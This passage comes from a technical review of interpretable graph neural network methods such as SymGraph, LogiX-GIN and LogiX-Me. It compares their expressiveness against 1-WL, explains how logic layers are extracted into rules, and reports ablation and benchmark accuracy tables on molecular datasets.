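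The orbit numbers have no chemical meaning either. The algorithm assigns them by sorting the orbits' hash strings alphabetically, so Orbit 0 of one shape is unrelated to Orbit 0 of another. Anyone who publishes such rules should print the shape beside each condition, with its orbits marked.

### What each component adds

Geng and colleagues removed three components in turn. They replaced the orbits with a simpler grouping by distance from the centre, reduced each count to whether the predicate occurs at all, and left out the genetic search. The table gives test accuracy in per cent with a decision tree as the final classifier, averaged over five random seeds.

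| Version | PROTEINS | Mutagenicity | NCI1 | BBBP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full system | 72.9 | 81.4 | 76.8 | 87.1 |
| Distance instead of orbits | 70.0 | 78.4 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Presence instead of counts | 66.7 | 80.1 | 74.2 | 84.6 |
| No genetic search | 69.2 | 79.8 | 75.3 | 86.3 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 3.1 points without orbits, 3.2 without counts and 1.9 without the search. With a random forest, the average losses were 3.2, 2.0 and 1.8 points. Accuracy fell in all 24 comparisons, which is good evidence that each component helps, although many of the differences are no larger than the spread between seeds. The largest drop, 6.2 points on PROTEINS without counts, is one of the least certain because the standard deviations there are 4.1 and 4.7 points.

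The orbit result is the most consistent, with a loss of 2.7 to 3.8 points on every dataset with both classifiers. The result for counts is relevant to GDLNN, which tests only for existence. On Mutagenicity, SymGraph without counts loses 1.3 points with a tree and 1.4 with a forest, which may be an acceptable loss for a simpler rule.

The claims about expressiveness depend mainly on the shape hash. None of the three ablations removes the hash or replaces it with an exact one, so they don't measure what it contributes.

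### What the shape hash can tell apart

Geng and colleagues present SymGraph as strictly more powerful than the 1-WL test. Their first argument is about the shapes of neighbourhoods, and it works for the standard example of two triangles and a hexagon. Each node's one-hop neighbourhood is a triangle in the first graph and a path of three nodes in the second. Colour refinement immediately distinguishes a triangle from a path, so SymGraph can tell the two graphs apart, while 1-WL on the whole graph cannot.

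The general proof assumes that the hash gives every shape its own identifier, with WL refinement as one way to achieve this. But WL refinement is the 1-WL test, which gives some different shapes the same result. NetworkX, a widely used Python graph library, includes a WL hash that starts from each node's number of neighbours and does not mark which node is the centre. Its documentation mentions "strong guarantees" that different graphs get different hashes, but some different graphs still get the same hash.

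A suitable test case compares a hub joined to every node of a hexagon with a hub joined to every node of two separate triangles. Both graphs have seven nodes and twelve edges. In both, the hub has six neighbours and each outer node is joined to the hub and two other outer nodes, so the 1-WL test cannot distinguish them.

At one hop, the hub's neighbourhood is the whole graph, so the hub gets the same hash in both graphs, but the outer nodes get different hashes. In the hexagon graph, an outer node's neighbourhood contains the node itself, the hub and two other outer nodes, with five edges among them. In the triangle graph, it has a sixth edge, which joins the two other outer nodes. SymGraph at one hop therefore distinguishes the graphs, but only through the outer nodes.

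Every node can reach every other within two hops through the hub, so all seven two-hop neighbourhoods are the whole graph. If the hash does not mark the centre, all of them get the same value in both graphs. If it does, colour refinement separates the graphs, because the two outer neighbours of a marked outer node are also neighbours of each other in the triangle graph but not in the hexagon graph.

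| Neighbourhood | Hub | Outer nodes | Result for the whole graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hop, centre unmarked | same hash | different hashes | distinguished |
| One hop, centre marked | same hash | different hashes | distinguished |
| Two hops, centre unmarked | same hash | same hash | not distinguished |
| Two hops, centre marked | same hash | different hashes | distinguished |

These two graphs also occur as neighbourhoods inside a larger pair. In the 4 × 4 rook's graph, the nodes are the squares of a chessboard, and an edge joins two squares if a rook can move between them. The Shrikhande graph also has 16 nodes with six neighbours each. Bevilacqua, Frasca and colleagues (2021), in *Equivariant Subgraph Aggregation Networks*, point out that every one-hop neighbourhood in the rook's graph is a hub with two triangles, and every one in the Shrikhande graph is a hub with a hexagon. Every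 node is the hub of its own neighbourhood, so there are no neighbourhoods centred on outer nodes that could distinguish the graphs. All 32 neighbourhoods have the same hash, and marking the centre doesn't change this because the hub already differs from the other nodes in its number of neighbours.

More hops do not help either, because each neighbourhood is the entire graph from two hops on. *Boosting the Cycle Counting Power of Graph Neural Networks with I$^2$-GNNs* (2022) shows, by working through the refinement, that the two graphs still look alike with one node marked. SymGraph with a WL hash therefore fails to distinguish this pair for every *L*. With the ideal hash that the proof assumes, it would succeed at one hop.

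Procedures stronger than 1-WL can separate the pair. *From Relational Pooling to Subgraph GNNs* (2023) shows that some of them distinguish the one-hop neighbourhoods but not the whole graphs, so a smaller neighbourhood is sometimes an advantage. *Improving Subgraph-GNNs via Edge-Level Ego-Network Encodings* (2023) describes edges as well as nodes, which separates the pair by counting six edges in one and five in the other.

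For molecules, this weakness of the hash rarely matters in practice. A carbon atom has at most four neighbours, so it cannot be a hub with six. Fixing the weakness with an exact canonical form would also take little computation, because a two-hop neighbourhood contains at most 1 + 4 + 12 = 17 atoms if no atom has more than four neighbours. The missing mark for the centre affects ordinary molecules more, as the alcohol and the ether showed.

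### Pairs that 1-WL distinguishes and SymGraph does not

To be strictly more powerful than 1-WL, a method must also distinguish every pair of graphs that 1-WL distinguishes. Bevilacqua and colleagues study a procedure similar to SymGraph's that runs 1-WL separately on each neighbourhood and compares the collections of results. To guarantee that it is at least as powerful as 1-WL, they have to include the whole graph along with the neighbourhoods, which SymGraph does not do.

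For example, the carbon skeletons of 2-methylhexane and 3-methylhexane, without hydrogens, have identical count vectors at one hop. Each has three carbons with one neighbour, three with two and one with three, which give three edges, three paths and one star.

The same happens at two hops, the setting for the molecular datasets, with 4-methylnonane and 5-methylnonane. Each consists of a chain of nine carbons with one extra carbon attached, to the fourth carbon of the chain in one case and to the fifth in the other. The branch is at least three bonds from either end of the chain, and no two-hop neighbourhood is large enough to reveal its exact position. The counts for both molecules are:

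- two paths of three nodes, two of four and two of five
- one star with three arms
- two paths of five with an extra node on the second position
- one path of five with an extra node in the middle

Since both molecules are trees, 1-WL distinguishes them, and so can a message-passing network with enough layers. SymGraph and 1-WL are therefore incomparable, since each distinguishes some graphs that the other cannot. The count vector records which local pieces a molecule has but not how they fit together.

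The second argument for SymGraph's expressiveness concerns the contents of a neighbourhood. It uses two graphs in which a central node's neighbours form two orbits of equal size. In one graph, the first orbit has feature α and the second has β, and in the other graph the features are swapped. SymGraph summarises the orbits separately, so its vectors for the two graphs differ. A message-passing network adds up the features of all the neighbours and gets the same sum for both graphs. Geng and colleagues conclude that the network's final embeddings are also equal, but their calculation covers only one round of message passing.

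A second round usually reveals the difference. In the chains O–C–N–C and N–C–O–C, the carbon between the oxygen and the nitrogen has the same colour after one round, because its neighbours are one oxygen and one nitrogen in both. But the oxygen has one neighbour in the first chain and two in the second. The second round passes that information to the carbon, so a two-layer network can tell the chains apart. SymGraph also finds its orbits by colour refinement, so its only possible advantage here comes from refining each neighbourhood separately, as in the argument about shapes.

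The third argument concerns counting. Geng and colleagues compare a graph that contains one copy of a motif with a graph that contains *k* separate copies. The mean, maximum and minimum of the node vectors are the same for both graphs, while SymGraph's counts are *k* times larger for the second. The comparison is correct but omits the sum, a common readout that is also *k* times larger. SymGraph's predicate counts are themselves a sum of one vector per atom, with a 1 in the position of the atom's predicate and 0 elsewhere. In their proofs, Bevilacqua and colleagues also use the fact that summing such one-hot vectors preserves the complete tally. SymGraph's advantage over a sum readout is that each entry of its total has a definition that a reader can check.

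SymGraph with a random forest is more accurate than GIN, and Geng and colleagues also take this as empirical evidence that SymGraph captures patterns beyond 1-WL. Other explanations are at least as likely. Zopf (2022), in *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need*, found that 1-WL identifies almost all graphs in most standard datasets, and that the highest accuracy possible with 1-WL is often close to 100%. A classifier can therefore beat GIN just by generalising better from a few thousand examples.

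Bevilacqua and colleagues found a similar pattern in neural experiments. Running GIN separately on each neighbourhood changed its accuracy from 76.2% to 76.7% on PROTEINS and from 82.7% to 81.4% on NCI1. On ZINC12k, a regression task where rings provide much of the predictive information, the same change halved the error, from 0.252 to 0.126. The extra power can help a great deal, but it makes little difference to accuracy on the usual classification benchmarks.

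### Why the neighbourhoods stay small

A larger *L* would let SymGraph record more of how the pieces fit together, but it would also divide the atoms among many more shapes. At one hop, the nitrogen of every nitro group bonded to a carbon has the same three-armed star around it. At two hops, the shape also depends on how many other neighbours that carbon has, which is none in nitromethane, one in nitroethane, two in nitrobenzene and three in 2-methyl-2-nitropropane. A rule for "contains a nitro group" would then need four predicates joined by OR to cover these molecules. In GDL, one program covers all four, because extra atoms never prevent a match.

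Each shape also has its own decision tree, which learns only from atoms whose neighbourhood has exactly that shape. As *L* grows, more shapes occur in just a few training molecules, so their trees have too few examples to learn from. Most entries of the count vector also become zero for most molecules. Geng and colleagues give this as their reason for stopping at two hops. The problem can appear even at one hop in graphs with highly connected nodes. One of their rules for BAMultiShapes uses predicate number 1,378, so the vocabulary has at least that many entries for a dataset of 1,000 graphs.

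If *L* is large enough, every neighbourhood is the whole molecule. For nitrobenzene this happens at five hops. All nine atoms then satisfy one predicate, which describes the complete molecule and has a count of 9. A new molecule whose skeleton does not occur in the training data would satisfy no predicate. Even at small *L*, individual atoms can fail to satisfy any predicate. The counts then add up to less than the number of atoms, which a builder can use as a warning that the rule ignores part of the molecule.

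Adding hops does not always help distinguish graphs either. Bevilacqua and colleagues give a pair of twelve-node graphs, each a circle with extra links, that 1-WL can separate when run on their two-hop neighbourhoods but not on their one-hop or three-hop neighbourhoods. The one-hop neighbourhoods are all identical stars. Each three-hop neighbourhood is the whole graph, and 1-WL cannot tell the two whole graphs apart.

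In chemistry, the main drawback of a small *L* is that a neighbourhood may not contain a whole ring. A two-hop neighbourhood around an atom in a five-membered ring contains the entire ring, so SymGraph can distinguish decalin from bicyclopentyl at two hops but not at one. In an isolated six-membered ring such as benzene, the two-hop neighbourhood contains only five of the six atoms, which form a path, so no single predicate can express that the ring closes. A builder who needs rules about six-membered rings has to use three hops and accept a sparser vocabulary, or add ring membership to the atom features beforehand.

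## Turning message-passing layers into logical formulas

Unlike SymGraph, LogiX-GIN and its successor LogiX-Me use a neural network, but they constrain its layers so that a program can convert the trained weights into logical formulas. Each layer's formulas refer to those of the previous layer, so a deeper network can describe a larger neighbourhood without a separate predicate for every shape. SymGraph needed those separate predicates, which limited it to two hops.

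### A layer that converts into a rule

The building block of both systems is the Transparent Explainable Logic Layer (TELL). Ragno, Plantevit and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Explainable Logic Layers*, introduced it for tables and images. It is an ordinary neural layer with binary inputs, weights that cannot be negative, and a sigmoid at the output:

$$y=\sigma(w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau z}}$$

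The bias *b* can be positive or negative, and τ sets how steep the sigmoid is. The output counts as true if it exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when the weights of the active inputs sum to more than −*b*.

AIhub's *TELL* (2025), an introduction by the layer's first author, works through the example σ(5*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + 2*x*₃ − 2.5). The active weights have to exceed 2.5. With τ = 1, the possible outputs are:

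| Active inputs | Sum including the bias | Output | Truth value |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| none | −2.5 | 0.076 | false |
| *x*₂ or *x*₃ alone | −0.5 | 0.378 | false |
| *x*₂ and *x*₃ | 1.5 | 0.818 | true |
| *x*₁ alone | 2.5 | 0.924 | true |
| *x*₁ and one other | 4.5 | 0.989 | true |
| all three | 6.5 | 0.998 | true |

The smallest sufficient sets are {*x*₁} and {*x*₂, *x*₃}, so the layer computes *x*₁ OR (*x*₂ AND *x*₃). Because no weight is negative, switching on another input cannot turn a true output false. The smallest sufficient sets therefore give the complete rule in DNF, with one clause per set.

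A negative weight would break this. In 5*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ − 4*x*₃ − 2.5, *x*₁ is sufficient only if *x*₃ is off or *x*₂ is on. TELL handles this by adding a negated copy of every input. Since −4*x*₃ equals 4(1 − *x*₃) − 4, the sum becomes 5*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + 4(1 − *x*₃) − 6.5, and its rule is (*x*₁ AND *x*₂) OR (*x*₁ AND NOT *x*₃). With negated copies, a TELL layer can compute anything an unconstrained layer with a threshold can. It cannot compute "*x*₁ or *x*₂ but not both", which takes two layers.

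For continuous inputs, TELL first compares each value with a learned threshold. It uses another sigmoid for this, so the result is only close to 0 or 1, and an extra loss term pushes it closer. Ragno and colleagues tested this on artificial data labelled by the rule (*x*₁ > 0.5 AND *x*₂ > 0.2) OR (*x*₁ > 0.5 AND *x*₃ > 0.7). The best of 15 runs recovered the rule with thresholds of 0.48, 0.20 and 0.70.

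Rules and predictions can still disagree when there are several classes, because each class has its own rule but the classifier picks the class with the highest output. If two classes score 0.45 and 0.30, it picks the first even though neither rule holds. On four real datasets, the F1 score for agreement between rules and predictions ranged from 96.2% to nearly 100%. When Ragno and colleagues instead compared each output with its own rule, agreement was 100% on all four.

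### Why extraction grows expensive

To extract a rule, a program sorts the weights from largest to smallest and adds inputs in that order. It records a set as soon as the sum passes the threshold, then backtracks and tries the next combination. This order guarantees that every recorded set is minimal, because the last input added has the smallest weight in the set and removing any other would lower the sum at least as much. The published pseudocode, however, lets the search add any unused input, including those earlier in the order, so a literal implementation would also return the redundant clause *x*₁ AND *x*₂ for the example above.

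The number of minimal sets can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. If 20 inputs have equal weights and any 10 are sufficient, the rule has 184,756 clauses. With 32 inputs and any 16 sufficient, it has about 601 million.

Extraction is much faster when a few large weights dominate. TELL encourages this by penalizing the weights and deleting the smallest ones partway through training. On a bird-recognition task with 768 inputs and 200 classes, extraction took 59 seconds on average. Extraction time is still exponential in the worst case, and Ragno and colleagues list long extraction times on complex datasets as a limitation.

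### How LogiX-GIN counts neighbours

Ragno, Plantevit and Robardet (2025), in *On Logic-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, built LogiX-GIN by putting TELL inside the message-passing network GIN. Every node holds a list of values that are meant to be 0 or 1, and each layer updates them in three steps:

1. Sum the neighbours' values. If a value means "this atom is an oxygen", the sum is the number of oxygen neighbours.
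2. Turn each count back into a binary value by testing whether it falls in a learned range.
3. Pass the binary values through a TELL layer, which combines them into a rule.

*The DM2L team publishes at NeurIPS 2025*, a notice from the developers' laboratory, LIRIS, contrasts these layer-by-layer rules with the explanations from other self-explainable networks, which only identify the most important part of the input.

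The second step needs a function that training can adjust. A single threshold would allow only conditions such as "at least two", so LogiX-GIN uses a Fourier series, a sum of sine waves that approximates a square wave. For a count *a*, with learned numbers *w* and *b*, it can be written as

$$\beta(a)=\mathrm{clamp}\left(\frac12\left(1+\frac{S(wa+b)}{S(\pi/2)}\right),0,1\right),\qquad S(\theta)=\sum_{i=0}^{T}\frac{\sin((2i+1)\theta)}{2i+1}$$

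Clamping cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. More terms make the steps sharper. With *w* = π/3 and *b* = −π/2, the function selects counts from 2 to 4:

| Count | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One sine term | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Four sine terms | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Sine waves repeat, so this condition also accepts counts from 8 to 10 and from 14 to 16, as the last column shows. Palumbo and colleagues include the repeats in their equation but paraphrase such a condition as "between 2 and 4". The paraphrase is safe for molecules, where few atoms have more than four neighbours. In a social network, however, a node could satisfy the condition with nine matching neighbours, which a reader of the paraphrase would not expect. Printing every accepted range up to the largest count in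 the data would prevent this misreading.

Because the function repeats, it can also accept sets of neighbour counts that graded modal logic cannot express. With *w* = π and *b* = π/2, for example, it accepts every even count, and no first-order formula expresses "an even number of neighbours" on graphs of unlimited degree. The translation works if the number of neighbours has an upper limit, because the formula can then list the accepted counts.

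### Stacking layers into nested formulas

Palumbo and colleagues give an example of a LogiX-GIN rule for MUTAG:

$$\exists^{\geq1}y\,\big(E(x,y)\wedge \mathrm{C}(y)\wedge\exists^{\geq1}z\,\big(E(y,z)\wedge \mathrm{N}(z)\wedge\exists^{\geq2}w\,(E(z,w)\wedge \mathrm{O}(w))\big)\big)$$

It has three nested quantifiers and so needs three layers. Nitrobenzene shows what each layer contributes:

| Layer | Condition on an atom | Atoms that satisfy it |
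|---:|---|---|
| 1 | nitrogen with at least two oxygen neighbours | the nitrogen |
| 2 | carbon next to an atom from layer 1 | the carbon bonded to the nitrogen |
| 3 | any atom next to an atom from layer 2 | the nitrogen and two ring carbons |

The nitrogen appears again in layer 3 because a formula can step from an atom to its neighbour and back. One nitro group therefore produces a count of 3 in nitrobenzene, but a count of 1 in nitromethane, where the carbon's only other neighbours are hydrogens. So a threshold on this count is not a threshold on the number of nitro groups.

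This rule also tests an atom's own element, but Palumbo and colleagues' update for LogiX-GIN uses only the neighbours' counts. Anyone reimplementing LogiX-GIN from those equations also has to pass the node's own values to the logic layer, as Barceló and colleagues did in their construction.

To classify a graph, LogiX-Me's readout takes the sum, mean and maximum of the node values at every layer and passes the results to a final TELL layer. A threshold on the sum means "at least *k* atoms satisfy this", and a threshold on the maximum means "some atom does". A threshold on the mean refers to a share of the atoms, which first-order logic cannot express, so a rule that uses the mean goes beyond the logic of the layers below.

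The similarly named LogiX (Ragno, Plantevit and Robardet, 2025) is a post-hoc method that uses a TELL layer to approximate the decision function of an already trained network, whereas in LogiX-GIN the logic layers make the prediction.

### Training with a teacher network

LogiX-GIN is hard to train directly. In *On Logic-Based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, Ragno attributes this to vanishing gradients. Training adjusts early layers by passing an error signal back through the later ones, and every sigmoid multiplies that signal by its slope. With τ = 1 the slope is at most 1/4, so five sigmoids shrink the signal to at most 1/1,024 of its size, before accounting for the weights. The Fourier function adds to the problem because, in the four-term row of the table above, its slope is exactly zero at every whole-number count, which leaves no signal for adjusting *w* and *b*.

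The developers solve this by distillation, one layer at a time. They first train an ordinary five-layer GIN as the teacher. It uses a Gumbel-Sigmoid, which adds random noise before the sigmoid. The noise would unpredictably flip values near 0.5, so the teacher learns to keep its values close to 0 or 1. The developers then train each logic layer to reproduce the corresponding teacher layer, which gives every layer its own target. Finally, they train the whole logic network on the class labels. The trained network makes predictions without the teacher, so errors in copying the teacher can lower accuracy but don't make the explanation wrong.

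LogiX-GIN takes much longer than GIN. Geng and colleagues measured total times of 4.4 hours versus 20 minutes on NCI1, and 57 minutes versus half a minute on BA-2Motifs. Ragno also lists slow training as a limitation and attributes it to the distillation that TELL requires.

### Rules about edges in LogiX-Me

LogiX-GIN ignores edge features, so it cannot distinguish a single bond from a double bond. LogiX-Me, by Palumbo and colleagues, adds a second TELL layer that operates on each edge before the sum:

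$$m_{vu}=\lambda_E(h_v,h_u,e_{vu}),\qquad h_v'=\lambda_N\Big(\beta\Big(\sum_{u\text{ a neighbour of }v} m_{vu}\Big)\Big)$$

*h* is the node values, *e* is the edge features, λ<sub>*E*</sub> is the edge layer and λ<sub>*N*</sub> is the node layer. With weights of 1 for "*v* is a carbon", "*u* is a nitrogen" and "the bond is single", and a bias of −2.5, the edge layer outputs true only if all three conditions are true. The sum then counts such bonds at *v*. Palumbo and colleagues call the resulting language Polyadic Graded Modal Logic, and it can express their example of a carbon joined to at least three carbons by single bonds.

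LogiX-Me has two settings that affect the length of its rules. One controls where it adds negated inputs, which double the number of inputs to a layer. LogiX-GIN adds them at every layer, while LogiX-Me can add them at every layer, only at the first, or not at all. Rules can still express some negation without them, because the Fourier function can select a count of exactly zero, which means "no neighbour satisfies this".

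The other setting controls whether the edge features go into every layer or only the first. Using them only in the first layer can lose information, although Palumbo and colleagues argue that this layer can capture everything needed from the edges because the features never change. Take a ring of four carbons, A, B, C and D, with double bonds A=B and C=D, an oxygen attached to B and a nitrogen attached to D. After one layer, A and C have identical values, since each has one carbon neighbour by a double bond and one by a single bond. Both have B and D as their neighbours, so later layers without bond types cannot distinguish them, even though only A is double-bonded to a carbon that carries an oxygen. For chemistry, it is therefore safer to supply the bond types at every layer.

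Training again starts with distillation from a teacher, this time of both the messages and the node values. During later training on class labels, the Fourier function gains more terms, so the steps start smooth and become sharper. A last phase prunes the weights, from the final layer back to the first, by penalising the ratio of their sum to the square root of their summed squares (Hoyer regularisation). The ratio is 1.73 for weights of (3, 3, 3), 1.57 for (5, 2, 2) and 1 for (9, 0, 0). The penalty therefore favours a few large weights over many equal ones, which also makes the rules shorter.

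### LogiX-Me against LogiX-GIN

Palumbo and colleagues compared the two systems on eleven classification tasks. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy, in per cent, over five seeds.

| Task | What is classified | LogiX-GIN | LogiX-Me |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| BA-2Motifs | graphs | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| BAMultiShapes | graphs | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| MUTAG | graphs | 81.1 ± 4.7 | 85.3 ± 4.4 |
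| Mutagenicity | graphs | 79.3 ± 1.3 | 78.6 ± 3.0 |
| NCI1 | graphs | 78.4 ± 1.3 | 77.6 ± 1.7 |
| BBBP | graphs | 86.4 ± 0.9 | 86.4 ± 2.0 |
| PROTEINS | graphs | 70.9 ± 5.6 | 75.2 ± 6.2 |
| Reddit-Binary | graphs | 85.6 ± 3.2 | 87.8 ± 3.3 |
| BAShapes | nodes | 93.4 ± 3.0 | 97.4 ± 1.6 |
| BACommunity | nodes | 85.7 ± 2.7 | 94.3 ± 1.0 |
| TreeGrid | nodes | 98.2 ± 0.9 | 99.4 ± 0.4 |

LogiX-Me is better on six tasks, equal on three and slightly worse on two, with an average gain of about two points. The gain on BACommunity is well outside the spread between seeds, unlike those on MUTAG and PROTEINS. The 4.2-point gain on MUTAG amounts to fewer than two of the 38 molecules in a test set.

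Palumbo and colleagues attribute the gains to patterns that LogiX-GIN cannot express, such as specific bond types. Their results give this little support. LogiX-Me gained nothing on Mutagenicity and BBBP, where bond types should be useful. The largest gain was on BACommunity, an artificial graph without edge features. Without them, a condition on a pair of nodes adds no expressive power to graded modal logic. For example, "at least two neighbours *y* such that *x* is red and *y* is blue" means the same as "*x* is red and has at least two blue neighbours". That gain must therefore come from something else, perhaps the extra layer, the closer distillation or the way LogiX-Me thresholds continuous features. No ablation tests these separately. LogiX-Me is more accurate than its unconstrained teacher on some tasks and less accurate on others.

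The example rules don't establish the advantage either. The LogiX-Me rule for MUTAG requires a carbon with a single bond to a nitrogen, and a nitrogen with a double bond to an oxygen. Palumbo and colleagues credit such rules with distinguishing real nitro groups from generic chains of carbon, nitrogen and oxygen. But the LogiX-GIN rule already excludes simple chains by requiring two oxygens on the nitrogen, whereas the LogiX-Me rule requires only one and so also accepts a nitroso group (C–N=O). The printed LogiX-Me formula also uses the nitrogen variable outside the scope of its quantifier, so the two conditions need not refer to the same atom. And since all the compounds in MUTAG are nitroaromatics, a rule that only detects nitro groups cannot explain a gain in accuracy.

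On readability, Palumbo and colleagues report that LogiX-Me's rules are slightly longer on average but reach their best accuracy with less nesting. They give no figures for either difference.

### Replacing layers with decision trees

An earlier method, GraphChef (Müller, Faber and colleagues, 2023), also starts with a trained message-passing network but replaces each layer with a decision tree. Every node in the network holds one of a small number of discrete states, and each tree computes a node's new state from its current state and the number of neighbours in each state. Pruning keeps the trees small. For example, a tree might assign state 3 to every nitrogen with at least two neighbours in the "oxygen" state, and the next tree can then count neighbours in state 3.

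*Logical Distillation of Graph Neural Networks* (Pluska, Welke and colleagues, 2024) introduced iterated decision trees, which learn from a trained network's intermediate values. Each round of trees defines new node properties, and the next round can count the neighbours that have them. The resulting model corresponds to formulas in an extension of C2. When the true rule was expressible in C2, the distilled trees were more accurate than the original network. This is possible because the trees can represent only logical rules, so they may discard errors the network had learned.

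Trees have two advantages over TELL. Their outputs are exactly discrete, so the formula always gives the same output as the model. A builder can also limit the number of leaves in advance, and a tree with eight leaves gives at most eight clauses, while a TELL layer can produce millions. The main risk is that errors accumulate across layers. If the first tree matches the network at 98% of the nodes and its errors are independent, the next tree has only about a 90% chance of receiving five correct states for a node with four neighbours. Trees fitted one after another cannot correct for such errors, but LogiX-GIN can, because all its layers can still adjust together during its final training on the labels.

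### When almost binary is not binary

The proof that TELL converts exactly into a rule assumes binary inputs. When layers are stacked, the second layer's inputs are the first layer's sigmoid outputs, which Palumbo and colleagues describe as approximately binary because the sigmoid is steep. Whether this approximation is close enough depends on how many of these values the next step adds up.

The TELL example shows how this can fail. Suppose an atom has three neighbours, and each has only *x*₂ active. The rule is false for all three, so the correct count is 0. But each neighbour outputs 0.378, so the sum is 1.13. The condition "at least one neighbour satisfies the rule" would then be true in the network but false in the extracted formula. With τ = 10 instead of 1, each neighbour outputs 0.007 and the sum is 0.02. Steeper sigmoids therefore make the formula more accurate, but they make the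 network harder to train.

If the learned ranges have boundaries halfway between whole numbers, the total error in a count must stay below 0.5. With four neighbours, keeping each value within 0.125 of 0 or 1 is enough. With 50 neighbours, each value may have to be within 0.01. For a sum readout over a molecule of 30 atoms, the corresponding margin is about 0.017. The formulas are therefore most likely to be wrong at well-connected nodes and in large graphs.

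After training, a builder can replace every sigmoid and Fourier function with a hard step that outputs only 0 or 1, and use that version for prediction. The extracted formula then matches the model exactly, provided the program has listed all the clauses and ranges. If the hard version is noticeably less accurate, the original network relied on values between 0 and 1, and its formulas left out part of what it computed.

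### Rules too long to read or extract

Even an exact formula can be too long to be useful. Suppose each value in a layer has a rule with four clauses of three conditions. Each rule is easy to read, but it refers to the previous layer twelve times. Substituting the earlier rules gives a two-layer formula that refers to the input features 144 times, and a five-layer formula that refers to them 248,832 times. Negation can add more length, since negating one of these rules and rewriting it in DNF can produce up to 81 clauses.

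Naming each intermediate predicate and reusing it avoids the expansion, but leaves the reader with up to 160 definitions to look up for five layers of 32 values. Pruning reduces the number, though the reader still has to work back through several layers to understand one condition. Adding layers also cannot overcome the limits of counting neighbours. The formulas cannot identify a ring itself, and a pattern of neighbour counts may be mistaken for the shape it usually accompanies.

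Rule extraction can become impractical at realistic depths. Geng and colleagues used the LogiX-GIN developers' public code to extract rules for BBBP. With the recommended two layers, the model was about as accurate as the developers had reported, and Geng and colleagues summarised the output partly by hand. The LogiX-GIN paper suggests that five layers may be more accurate, but extraction at that depth took more than ten hours on a high-end graphics card. This is a single attempt by the developers of a competing system, but it is consistent with the exponential worst case of TELL's search. A builder should test extraction on a shallow network first and add layers only if they improve accuracy.

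A newer design avoids nested rules by using logic only in the last step. *Optimal Transport Prototypes and Symbolic Logic Combination for Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Vincent, Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that compares each graph with learned prototypes and passes the similarity scores to a transparent logic layer. The rule is only one layer deep, but its conditions have the form "this graph is similar enough to prototype 4", so a chemist cannot check them atom by atom.

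## What a readable final classifier costs in accuracy

In most of these systems, a final step turns the predicates into a label, and a builder can replace that step while keeping the predicates. This makes it a good place to measure what readability costs. If a decision tree and a random forest receive the same predicate counts and the forest is more accurate, the predicates cannot be the reason. The main options are:

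| Final classifier | Example | How it reaches a label | What a reader can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| single best pattern | PL4XGL | the highest-scoring matching pattern decides | that pattern |
| decision tree | SymGraph | thresholds on counts, one after another | one clause per path |
| logic layer | LogiX-Me | a weighted sum that must pass a threshold | a rule in DNF |
| sum of pattern scores | ProgNet | each matching pattern adds to or subtracts from the total | the score of each pattern |
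| random forest | SymGraph | majority vote of many trees | the importance of each predicate |
| neural network | GDLNN | layers of trained weights | importance scores from a separate method |

### One tree or many

Geng and colleagues tested SymGraph with a single decision tree and with a random forest, in which each tree is trained on a random sample of the training graphs and chooses each split from a random subset of the predicates. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over five seeds, in per cent.

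| Dataset | Tree | Forest | Gain from the forest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NCI1 | 76.8 ± 1.6 | 84.7 ± 1.1 | 7.9 |
| MUTAG | 82.6 ± 2.3 | 90.5 ± 2.4 | 7.9 |
| PROTEINS | 72.9 ± 4.1 | 78.9 ± 1.8 | 6.0 |
| IMDB-BINARY (networks of film actors) | 74.5 ± 2.4 | 78.6 ± 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Mutagenicity | 81.4 ± 1.0 | 84.8 ± 1.1 | 3.4 |
| BACE | 80.6 ± 1.5 | 83.4 ± 1.0 | 2.8 |
| BBBP | 87.1 ± 1.2 | 89.5 ± 1.7 | 2.4 |
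| ClinTox (toxicity in clinical trials) | 92.9 ± 1.1 | 92.8 ± 0.9 | −0.1 |
| BA-2Motifs | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BAMultiShapes | 97.5 ± 0.5 | 96.7 ± 0.8 | −0.8 |

On the eight real datasets, the forest gains 4.3 points on average. The NCI1 result is the most convincing because the gap is several times the spread between seeds and corresponds to about 65 of the 822 test molecules. The equally large gap on MUTAG amounts to only three molecules.

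The choice of final classifier matters more than any of the three components that Geng and colleagues removed in their ablations: orbits, counts and the genetic search. With one of these removed, the system with a forest still beat the complete system with a tree in 11 of 12 comparisons. The search scores candidate vocabularies with a decision tree, so the predicates should, if anything, suit the tree better than the forest.

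The gap probably arises because a tree divides its training graphs at every split. The lower splits depend on few molecules, so a slightly different training set would produce different ones. A forest averages out much of this variation, and it can also combine many weak signals that would not all fit on one path. The forest has no advantage on the two artificial datasets, where a short rule determines the label. ClinTox is of little use for measuring the gap, since all ten methods in the comparison scored between 91.4% and 92.9%, probably because most of its molecules belong to one class.

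### One pattern or a neural network

PL4XGL and GDLNN mine their patterns with the same procedure, but PL4XGL classifies with a single pattern, while GDLNN passes all the matches to a neural network. ProgNet lies between them. The percentage accuracies below come from Jeon and Park for PL4XGL and GDLNN, and from Jeon and colleagues for ProgNet.

| Dataset | PL4XGL | ProgNet | GDLNN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
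| NCI1 | 72.7 | 81.5 | 83.3 |
| Mutagenicity | 76.9 | 79.7 | 81.1 |
| PROTEINS | 62.1 | 71.1 | 68.1 |
| ENZYMES (six classes of enzyme) | 50.0 | 64.6 | 68.3 |
| BBBP | 86.3 | 86.7 | 88.2 |
| BACE | 82.8 | 82.8 | 84.4 |
| PTC (cancer in rats) | 67.6 | 72.3 | 68.8 |
| MUTAG | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
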